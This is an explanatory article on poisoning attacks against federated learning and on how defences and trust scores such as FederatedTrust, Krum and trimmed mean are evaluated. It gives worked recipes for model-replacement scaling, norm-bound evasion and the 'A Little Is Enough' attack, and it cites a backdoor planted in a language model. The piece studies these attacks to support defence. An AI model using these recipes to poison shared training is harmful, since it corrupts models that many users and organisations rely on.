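# Trustworthiness in Federated Learning: How Defences Are Tested Against Adaptive Attackers

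## Federated learning, poisoning and how an attack is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called an update. A central server combines the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the words people type and the photographs they take would make good training data, but much of it is too private to collect. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) report in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that Google went on to use the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey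 Siri" voice classifier.

Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot look at the examples behind an update and cannot easily tell whether the update came from honest training. In a poisoning attack, a client sends a corrupted update, which may damage the model that every other client then receives. How far anyone can trust a federated model depends largely on how well the server handles these attacks.

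### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server first selects some clients; phones usually qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. It sends them the current global model, a list of numbers (parameters) written $w_t$ for round $t$. Each selected client $k$ trains this model further on its own data to get its own version $w_t^k$, and returns the difference $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$. The server averages these differences, adds the average to the global model, and begins the next round with the result. Avent and colleagues estimate that a model for phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

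In symbols, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected clients, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $\eta$ is a step size that experiments commonly set to 1. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. McMahan and colleagues proposed this method, which is called federated averaging. A formula that combines updates is called an aggregation rule, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that federated averaging was still the most widely used one. Many defences replace this average or alter the updates before they enter it.

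A small example shows why. Suppose the model has a single parameter, $\eta$ is 1, and five clients hold equal amounts of data. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth is honest too and sends 1.0, the parameter rises by 1.0. Now suppose the fifth client wants it to fall by 1.0 instead. The five updates must then sum to −5.0, and the honest ones already contribute 4.0, so the fifth client sends −9.0:

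$$\frac{0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 - 9.0}{5} = -1.0 .$$

If the server doesn't limit the size of an update, a single client that knows the sum of the other clients' updates can move a plain average to any value, not just −1.0.

In practice the attacker rarely knows that sum, but late in training the model has nearly converged, so honest updates are small and the attacker can treat them as zero. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting attack in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* To replace the global model with a corrupted model $w^*$, the attacker sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$ with $\beta = n/(\eta n_k)$. Multiplying by $\beta$ cancels the dilution from averaging. With 30 clients of equal size in a round and $\eta = 1$, $\beta$ is 30.

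### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

Assuming that an attacker controls one client in five is generous, and how realistic it is depends on the setting. In the cross-device setting, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other small devices. The server typically uses between 50 and 5,000 in a round, and a given device may never take part twice. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, up to about a hundred, and usually all of them take part in every round. Avent and colleagues point out that one compromised client may be negligible among phones but have an enormous effect among hospitals.

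Random selection also makes the number of malicious clients vary from round to round. If an attacker controls 1% of ten million phones and the server draws 100 per round, a round contains one malicious phone on average, but about 37% of rounds contain none.

Honest clients' data also differs, because people write in different languages, photograph different things, and use an app far more or less than others. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). It makes training harder and defence harder still, because a rule that flags unusual updates must distinguish malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data.

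Most experiments have to create this unevenness artificially, because standard test collections such as CIFAR-10 (60,000 small pictures in ten classes) come as a single pile. The common tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw for each client a class mix

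$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the overall mix of classes, and then fill the client's dataset in those proportions. The number $\alpha$ controls the unevenness. When it is very large, every client has the overall mix; as it approaches zero, each client holds pictures of one class only. In their experiments 100 clients received 500 images each.

Other papers, such as *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023), instead divide each class among the clients in Dirichlet proportions, so clients end up with different amounts of data as well as different mixes of classes. The same $\alpha$ can therefore describe rather different experiments. Researchers also disagree about what counts as very uneven. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.5$ to represent severe heterogeneity, while *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* goes down to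 0.001. Most studies try only one uneven setting, according to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), although the same defence can behave very differently from one split to another.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Decoding FL Defenses*. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server used trimmed mean, a rule that discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack. They attribute the larger drop to honest updates lying further apart when the data are more uneven, which makes a malicious update harder to tell from an honest one.

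### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the training examples on a client. The usual form is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels pictures of cats as dogs, for example, and the client's software trains on them as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any update, like the −9.0 above. A model poisoner can do whatever a data poisoner can, because poisoned data do their harm by changing the update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that the reverse is false, though they knew of no formal proof. Data poisoning may be possible on many more devices than model poisoning, because the attacker only has to tamper with what a device records rather than take over its software. But a defence tested only against label flipping has not been tested against the less restricted attacker.

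Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that carry a trigger, but leaves it working normally on all others. The trigger might be a small mark that makes an image classifier label green cars as birds, or it might be something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted a backdoor in a language model that made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

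It is not obvious whether untargeted or backdoor attacks are more worrying. Sun and colleagues regard untargeted attacks as easier to detect because overall performance drops, whereas the defender of a backdoored model does not know what to look for. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that untargeted poisoning matters more for deployed systems because it affects many users and can go unnoticed for a long time. Both are probably right about different sizes of attack, since a collapse in accuracy is hard to miss, but a loss of a percentage point or two could be mistaken for the result of bad tuning.

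### Norm bounding

The −9.0 in the example stands out by its size, and so do the boosted updates of real attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a larger scaling factor made their backdoor more accurate and also increased the length of the attacker's update. A simple defence follows: the server sets a limit $M$ and shrinks any update that exceeds it. The length in question is the Euclidean norm $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Norm bounding replaces each update with

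$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

and then averages as before. An update within the limit passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and comes down to length $M$.

With $M = 1.2$ in the example, the four honest updates are unchanged and −9.0 becomes −1.2, so the average is $(4.0 - 1.2)/5 = 0.56$. The attacker still slows the model but no longer reverses it. In general, with $\eta = 1$ and $m$ clients of equal weight, one client can contribute a change of length at most $M/m$ per round, though it can try again in the next round.

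Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One malicious client appeared in every round and tried to make the model classify 7s by certain writers as 1s. They assumed the attacker knew $M$ and trained the backdoor to stay within it. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the updates then helped. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2.

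A small change in the limit can therefore make it useless. *RoFL* (2021) also recommends a limit close to the length of honest updates, but notes that the server has to estimate that length from a batch that may include malicious updates. The defence also weakens as the attacker controls more clients in a round. If the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, it cannot measure individual lengths without an additional mechanism.

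### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker's aim, knowledge and capability. The attacker may aim to lower accuracy in general or to plant a particular backdoor. An attacker who controls even one selected client can read the global model, because the server sends it to the clients. The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, its settings (such as $M$) and the updates of honest clients. Capability covers how many clients the attacker controls, how often the server selects them, whether they can coordinate, and whether the attacker can alter updates or only data.

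The experiments by Khan and colleagues are typical. Their attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, controls 20% of the clients, and can make them send anything. The attacker knows the aggregation rule and usually every honest update, though in a weaker version the honest updates are unknown.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence in use and designs updates to get past it, though researchers disagree about how much an attack must be tailored to count as adaptive. A full-information attacker also knows the defence's settings and sees every honest update before sending their own. Few real attackers could do this, but the assumption is useful as a worst case because a defence that withstands every attack available to such an attacker also withstands anyone with the same clients and less information. Avent and colleagues use the similar term "adaptability" differently, to mean the ability to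 change an attack during training.

### The usual measures

Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Comparing the defence with plain averaging when no attacker is present shows how much accuracy the defence itself loses. The attack's remaining effect is the drop in the defended model's accuracy when it is attacked, which was eight percentage points in the clothing experiment at $\alpha = 0.5$.

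For backdoors the main measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs given the attacker's chosen label}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}} .$$

The test should leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, since a clean model would classify them correctly and each would be counted as a successful attack. A low attack success rate is evidence of a good defence only if the model is still accurate. A ruined model that guesses at random among ten classes has an attack success rate of about 10%, but its accuracy is also about 10%.

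Some defences try to identify malicious clients and remove them. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the detector flags as malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and a detector flags 24 clients, 16 of them correctly, it has missed 4 of 20, a false negative rate of 20%, and wrongly flagged 8 of 80, a false positive rate of 10%. Adjusting the threshold to lower one rate generally raises the other. When data is heterogeneous, the wrongly flagged clients are likely to be those with unusual examples, and the model learns nothing from those examples once the clients are removed. Neither rate measures how much harm the missed clients can do, so accuracy or attack success is also needed.

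### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

A defence relies on some property that separates malicious updates from honest ones, such as excessive length. Stopping a fixed list of attacks shows only that those attacks had the property. An attacker who has read the defence's description can look for a harmful update that lacks the property, just as the fifth client in the example could send −1.2 from the start.

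*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presents a backdoor attack built to pass norm bounding. The attack anticipates other clients' updates and succeeds under a tight norm limit, even when the attacker has few chances to take part. It fails against Krum and median aggregation, which it was not built to pass.

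## What makes a federated system trustworthy: the FederatedTrust score

Resistance to poisoning is one reason to rely on a federated model, but hospitals, phone owners and regulators also care about privacy, fairness and who is accountable for mistakes. Researchers group these qualities as "trustworthiness", and some have tried to express them all in a single number. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that rates a federated system from 0 to 1.

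*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) defines trust as the expectation that clients and servers will act as intended. Trustworthiness is whatever would justify that expectation. A hospital may trust a badly run server because it has never heard of a problem, or distrust a well-run one because it has seen no evidence of how it is run.

### Who relies on whom

Clients rely on the server to combine their updates as agreed and not to extract private information from them. A common assumption is that the server is "honest but curious", which *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) uses to mean that it follows the protocol but may try to learn about the clients' data. That paper also considers clients who pass their secrets to such a server, so a client may also have to worry about other clients. To justify its trust, a client would need evidence that the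 server computed the agreed result, and a limit on what anyone could infer from the client's update.

The server relies on clients to train on real data and send the true result. *SMTFL* (2025) gives several reasons why they might not. Many people do not know how to secure their devices, so attackers can take over those devices. A competitor may join to sabotage the model. A client with too little data may invent an update, and another may skip training to save computing power and return a slightly altered copy of the global model. The server would need evidence that each update came from real training on suitable data.

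A zero-knowledge proof could supply part of that evidence, because it lets a client prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* proposes such proofs for the client's identity, its data, its training, the evaluation of the model and the aggregation. But a proof of correct training does not rule out poisoning, since a client can run the software correctly on mislabelled pictures.

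Users rely on the finished model, and many of them never took part in training it. They would need evidence that it works for people like them and that nobody has planted a backdoor. Raj P V and colleagues also count users among the possible adversaries, because they have access to the final model.

A system can justify one party's trust in another without justifying trust in the reverse direction. *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction* (2026) defines trust in both directions for a single message between two parties. The sender must ensure that the message is authentic, and the receiver must keep it confidential. FederatedTrust covers fewer directions because Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues assume that the server is honest and has a dependable administrator. A client therefore cannot use their score to decide whether to rely on the server.

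### What official frameworks ask for

The European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019 that set out seven requirements. People should stay in control of an AI system and be able to oversee it. The system should be safe and technically robust, protect privacy and handle data properly, and be open about how it works. It should treat people fairly and benefit society and the environment rather than harm them, and someone should be accountable for its results.

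The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers similar topics. According to *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, S and colleagues, 2026), the framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 emphasise governance, transparency, accountability, fairness and risk management, but neither explains how to apply these principles in each round of federated training.

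Several of the properties change when no party sees all the data, fairness most of all. The usual test compares a model's performance for one demographic group with its performance for everyone else, but Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues note that calculating this across a federation would reveal sensitive facts about the clients' data. Federated learning also adds the question of fairness between clients, which means that the server selects them equally often and the model is equally accurate for each. This doesn't guarantee fairness between demographic groups, because a model could be equally accurate at every hospital and still be less accurate for women at all of them.

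Explanations are also harder to produce. A common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features to show how much each mattered. If every client records the same features about different people, SHAP still works, but it may reveal more about those features to the server than the clients would like. If each client records different features about the same people, nobody has the full set, so standard SHAP does not apply directly.

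Updates in federated learning can carry enough information for someone to infer the original data, so privacy is not automatic. Accountability depends on clients describing their own data honestly, in documents that must not disclose too much about it. The system must also be robust to attackers who take part in the training. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Ge and Koshizuka, 2026) describes more ordinary failures, such as a factory that stays connected while training on stale or incomplete sensor readings, which the server cannot directly detect.

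### How FederatedTrust calculates its score

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues wanted a single assessment because earlier research had mostly studied these properties separately and tried to improve rather than measure them. They argue that designers need to measure these properties before choosing countermeasures. In the master's thesis behind the program, *Quantifying the Trustworthiness Level of Federated Learning Models* (2022), Xie explains that the report at the end of training is meant to show which parts of a system to improve.

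They first drew up a list of more than 30 metrics under six headings, which they call pillars. Five are familiar from the wider literature on trustworthy AI, and they added "federation" for the way the system manages its clients and models. The working program uses 20 of the metrics:

| Pillar | Metrics in the program |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Use of differential privacy; an attacker's uncertainty about which client is the target; privacy risk at the chosen noise level |
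| Robustness | "Certified robustness"; test accuracy; use of personalisation; number of clients |
| Fairness | Evenness of participation, of accuracy across clients, and of classes in the data |
| Explainability | Type of model; size of model; variation in the importance of features |
| Accountability | Whether the documentation covers the project, participants, data, configuration and system |
| Federation | Use of a client selection scheme; aggregation rule |

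The program converts every result to a number from 0 to 1. Yes-or-no metrics become 1 or 0, and accuracy stays as it is. The score for the number of clients rises in steps of 0.2, from 0 at ten clients to 1 at a million. Plain federated averaging gets 0.8493 for its aggregation rule, a figure taken from a benchmark of different rules.

Within each pillar, related metrics form groups called notions. By default the program averages the metrics in each notion, then the notions in each pillar, then the six pillars:

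$$P = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N}\frac{1}{|n|}\sum_{m \in n} s_m, \qquad T = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_6}{6}.$$

Here $s_m$ is the converted result for metric $m$, $N$ is the set of notions in a pillar, $P$ is the pillar's score and $T$ is the overall score. Users can change the weights at each level.

### The scores in the experiments

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues ran five experiments. In three, they trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, and in the other two, a model to detect attacks in the network traffic of nine internet-connected devices, with one client per device. The table gives the overall score and four of the six pillars for four of the runs.

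| Experiment | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Explainability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 10 clients | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Handwriting, 50 clients, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 20$ | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Network traffic, federated averaging | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Network traffic, median, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 4$ | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

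The two handwriting results do not fit the formula. The four pillars in the table rose by a total of 0.60 between the runs, and the federation pillar stayed the same, so the overall score should have risen by 0.10. Only a fall of about 0.60 in accountability could have cancelled that rise, but both runs used the same project documentation. One of the two overall figures is probably wrong, although the journal version, Sánchez Sánchez (2024), repeats both.

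The privacy scores show how a yes-or-no metric can mislead. Differential privacy adds random noise so that including or excluding one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 20$, that factor is about 485 million, which guarantees almost nothing, and the run scored 0 on the program's measure of privacy risk. But it also received a full point for using differential privacy, and the privacy pillar's score rose from 0.31 to 0.64. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this amount of noise was not effective.

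In the network experiments, the overall score rose from 0.57 to 0.68 while accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.98. The paper presents this as evidence that better design choices can make a system more trustworthy with little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from privacy and fairness. The robustness pillar's score rose by 0.05, which added less than 0.01 to the overall score.

### What the robustness pillar measures

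The 50-client handwriting run makes the robustness score easy to take apart. Certified robustness was 0.19, accuracy was 0.93 and the number of clients earned 0.2. The system did not use personalisation, which adapts the model to individual clients, so that metric was 0. A plain average gives

$$\frac{0.19 + 0.93 + 0 + 0.2}{4} = 0.33,$$

which matches the reported score. (Averaging by notion first, as the formula prescribes, would give 0.285.) Accuracy supplies 70% of the total, and it was measured with no attack under way. If an untargeted attack then cut accuracy by ten percentage points, this metric would lower the robustness pillar by 0.025 and the overall score by about 0.004. A successful backdoor would leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

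The program calculates "certified robustness" with a method called CLEVER, which estimates how much someone would have to alter an input before the finished model changed its answer. This estimate is useful for understanding attacks on a model in service, but poisoning happens earlier, during training. A model that is stable under small changes to its inputs may still respond to a backdoor trigger.

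The number of clients is also a doubtful measure of robustness. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues reason that a larger federation is more reliable, but certified robustness fell in the 50-client run. They suggest that more clients also give attackers more ways in and more chances to collude.

Their longer list included two metrics that deal with poisoning directly, but they left both out of the program. "Poisoning defence" records whether the system has a defence. They omitted it because the software framework they used did not record this. "Empirical robustness" measures what happens when someone attacks the system, and they worked through the boosted-update attack described earlier as an example. They omitted it because they judged the number of possible attacks too large to test. Certified robustness does not cover the gap, for the reason above, though they suggested it could.

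None of the 20 metrics therefore requires anyone to run a poisoning attack, let alone one designed by someone who knows the defence. The experiments contained no attackers either. The program also doesn't score defences properly. In the last network experiment, the server replaced the average with the median, which ignores extreme values. The median of the updates in the earlier example (0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −9.0) is 1.0. The program counted this change under federation instead of robustness, which raised the federation pillar from 0.92 to 0.94.

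### How an average hides a weak pillar

Because the overall score is an average, strength in one pillar compensates for weakness in another. Good documentation can therefore offset a weak defence in the score, though it would not protect a hospital from sabotage. The best system in the experiments scored 0.68 overall with a robustness of 0.36. If its robustness had been 0, it would still have scored 0.62, more than any of the other three systems in the table.

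The program reports the pillars as well as the total, and a user who cares about poisoning can give robustness more weight. But more weight on accuracy and the number of clients would not help much. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues concede that choosing weights is difficult and that they had not fully evaluated whether their conversion scales suit other systems.

An extension of the program makes the problem more visible. *Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) added a seventh pillar for environmental impact, the one EU requirement that the original had left out. The pillar covers the carbon intensity of the electricity, the efficiency of the hardware and the complexity of the federation. The paper then describes a hypothetical company choosing between a project in Johannesburg with 1,000 clients and 1,000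 rounds and one in Zurich with ten clients and ten rounds. Both had low robustness because neither was designed to resist attacks. Adding the new pillar lowered the Johannesburg project's trust score from 0.58 to 0.53 and raised the Zurich project's from 0.63 to 0.65.

This is a reasonable way to compare environmental impact but an odd measure of whether to trust the resulting model, since Zurich's total rose largely because Switzerland has cleaner electricity. Having many clients also now earns a federation points for robustness but loses it points for sustainability. Feng and colleagues recognise that they have no ground truth to check the new pillar against.

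More recent work gives another reason to assess the properties separately. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) measured how much each client contributed to a model's accuracy, its fairness, its stability under random noise and its resistance to deliberately altered inputs. The experiments used images, film reviews and census records, with 4 or 20 clients. A client's contribution to one property was largely independent of its contribution to the others, and clients who helped accuracy sometimes harmed another property. Pejo concludes that no single metric is adequate.

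That study is about individual clients rather than whole systems, and its attacks alter test inputs rather than updates. But it handles accuracy better than FederatedTrust. Its resistance score counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so higher accuracy alone does not make a model appear more resistant.

### Scores for individual clients

Other researchers give each client its own "trust score", which the server can use to decide whom to include or reward. In *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026), the score is a weighted sum that changes after every round and falls when a client is inactive for a long time. Ge and Koshizuka have each participant send signed summaries of the state of its equipment, the quality of its data and its compliance with agreed policies. Their prototype has two participants, and the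 resulting scores do not yet affect the training. A signature shows who sent a summary and that nobody altered it on the way, but a dishonest participant can sign a false summary.

Janardhan and colleagues, at the technology company Infosys, tested what happens when participants do lie. Their server rates client $i$ in round $t$ by

$$Q_i^{(t)} = 0.35\,C_i^{(t)} + 0.25\,F_i^{(t)} + 0.15\,E_i^{(t)} + 0.25\,(1 - A_i^{(t)}),$$

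where $C$ measures compliance with policy, $F$ fairness, $E$ the consistency of the model's explanations, and $A$ how far the update lies from the median of all updates in the round. The client's trust score is then 70% of its previous score plus 30% of $Q$, and a higher score gives its update more weight. Certain failures, such as an invalid signature or false evidence, set $Q$ to zero and exclude the client for that round, however well it does on everything else. This avoids the worst effect of a plain average.

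They simulated ten organisations training a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In one test, two of the ten exaggerated their fairness and explanation scores by 0.25. The server caught none of the 250 false reports when it accepted clients' figures, but caught all of them when it recalculated the figures on its own data. Feng and colleagues assume that clients report their metrics truthfully, and this result shows how important that assumption is. However, the server can recalculate the metrics only if it has suitable test data and can see each client's update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

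The poisoning test is less convincing because the attack did no noticeable harm even without a defence. Two clients reversed the direction of their updates and made them three times as large. The system clearly identified these clients, cutting their average weight from 0.10 to 0.0037, but accuracy was 84.0% with the system and 84.1% with plain averaging. The attackers' updates were probably too small to reverse the average. If eight honest clients each send 1 and two attackers each send −3, the average is 0.2, which is smaller than it should be but still points the right way. To reverse it, the attackers would have had to multiply their updates by more than four.

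The system also often penalised honest clients. When all ten clients were honest and had similar data, it reduced a client's weight or excluded it in 99.76% of cases, mainly because the ordinary model already broke the strict fairness limit. With uneven data, it excluded 15 of 50 honest clients in the final rounds of five runs and reduced the weight of another 26. The reported 100% rate of intervention against malicious clients therefore means little without the figures for those clients' weights.

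Janardhan and colleagues tested only this fixed form of model poisoning. An attacker who knew the scoring rules could keep a harmful update just below the anomaly threshold, report its fairness and explanation scores truthfully, and retain much more influence.

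## Krum and trimmed mean: proofs of robustness and the attacks that followed

A mathematical proof of robustness can cover every update an attacker might send, unlike a test against a fixed list of attacks. Krum (2017) and trimmed mean (2018) are aggregation rules with such proofs. By the end of 2019, researchers had published attacks that seriously damaged models trained with either rule.

Papers on these rules usually call malicious clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. Let $n$ be the number of clients in a round and $f$ the number of malicious ones.

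### Two rules that ignore outliers

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average can withstand even one malicious client, for the reason that the −9.0 example showed. Their alternative, Krum, does not average at all. The server gives each update $x_i$ a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $x_i$. It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

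Counting only the nearest neighbours matters because attackers can collude. If the score included the distance to every update, one attacker could send an extreme update that drags the average far from the honest updates, and another could send that average. The average has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates, so the server would choose it.

Suppose six honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and there is one attacker. Then $n = 7$, $f = 1$, and each score uses four neighbours.

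| Update | Score if the attacker sends −10 | Score if the attacker sends 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.1425 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | **0.0625** |
| 1.0 | **0.10** | 0.0825 |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.1225 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Attacker's | 479.66 | 0.09 |

When the attacker sends −10, Krum picks 1.0, as it would with no attacker. A less extreme value, 0.85, shifts Krum's choice to 0.9. Krum does not select the attacker's update, which affects the result only by giving 0.9 another close neighbour.

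Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter, removes the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n - 2b$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed this rule together with the median, and their proof requires $b$ to be at least $f$.

With $b = 1$ in the example, the result is 1.00 if the attacker sends any value below 0.8, and 1.12 if the attacker sends any value above 1.4. The honest average is 1.07. The attacker can therefore choose a result between 1.00 and 1.12, but gains nothing by sending −10 instead of 0.79.

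### What the proofs guarantee

The proof for Krum must cover the case where the server selects a malicious update, which requires that update to score no higher than any honest client's. Each honest client's score leaves out the $f+1$ updates furthest from it. Only $f$ updates are malicious, so at least one of those left out is honest, and any malicious update that is counted is no further away than that honest one. Distances between honest updates therefore bound the honest client's score, and so also the distance of the selected update.

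Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient $g$, which is the update that unlimited data would give. They also assume that $2f + 2 < n$ and that the noise is small:

$$\eta \sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$. Under these conditions Krum's output points, on average, in a direction that improves the model.

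The noise condition is hard to meet. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, $\eta$ is about 36, so the true gradient must be more than 36 times as long as the typical error in an honest update. Clients can reduce the noise by using more examples for each update, but halving it takes four times as many. As training converges, the true gradient also shrinks towards zero, but the noise may not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which they describe as "almost flat". If $\eta$ is large, training may enter this region long before the model performs well.

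Yin and colleagues prove a different kind of result. They suppose that each client holds $N$ examples, all drawn from the same distribution, and that extreme gradient values are rare in a precise sense (the gradients are "sub-exponential"). They also require the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to be strongly convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If $b$ is proportional to $f$, the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is then at most of the order of

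$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} .$$

The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the first is twice the second, ignoring constants. Yin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $f$, $n$ and $N$, so they call the rule "order-optimal". For the non-convex losses of neural networks, they prove only that the true gradient becomes small at some point in training.

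The expression leaves out several factors, including the number of parameters $d$, which multiplies the full bound, so the guarantee may be too loose to be informative for a network with a million parameters. The assumption about extreme values also matters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if one assumes only that the gradients' covariance is bounded, trimmed mean's error from attackers grows with $\sqrt{d}$, whereas other estimators avoid this.

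The experiments by Yin and colleagues were much narrower than their theorem. Forty machines trained a classifier for handwritten digits, and 5% of them replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$. Accuracy was 76.8% with plain averaging and 86.9% with trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% without an attack. The attack poisoned the data in a fixed way and was not designed to evade trimmed mean.

### A Little Is Enough

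Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, observed that earlier defences expected malicious updates to lie far from honest ones. Their attack stays close instead. For every parameter $j$, all the attacker's clients send

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j ,$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, because the clients under its control can train normally first and estimate both numbers from their own results.

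The attacker wants $z$ as large as possible while enough honest clients still lie beyond the malicious value. In the February 2019 version of the paper, $f$ attackers among $n$ clients need $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ honest clients to form a majority, and $z$ is the largest value for which a normal variable falls below $z$ with probability less than $(n-s)/n$. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, $s$ is 2, $(n-s)/n$ is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75. The malicious value is then likely to be the median.

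Krum is vulnerable to the same update because that update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. If honest updates vary independently, the expected squared distance between two of them is $2\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The expected squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one is $(1+z^2)\sum_j \sigma_j^2$, which is smaller when $z$ is below 1. The attackers also send identical updates, and the zero distance between them lowers their scores further.

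Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and set $z = 1$. The clients' data were identically distributed, as the proofs require. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The accuracy losses in the table must be percentages of that figure, because accuracy could not fall by 66 percentage points from 59.6%.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy under attack |
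|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then applies a form of trimmed mean to them. It is meant to counter attackers who hide a large change to one parameter in an update that is close to the others by Krum's distance measure.

Krum's result is about what one would expect if it chose a malicious update in nearly every round. For comparison, accuracy was 20.9% when Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by one standard deviation and used no defence. Plain averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the shift, but that is no reason to use it, since a single boosted update can still control the average.

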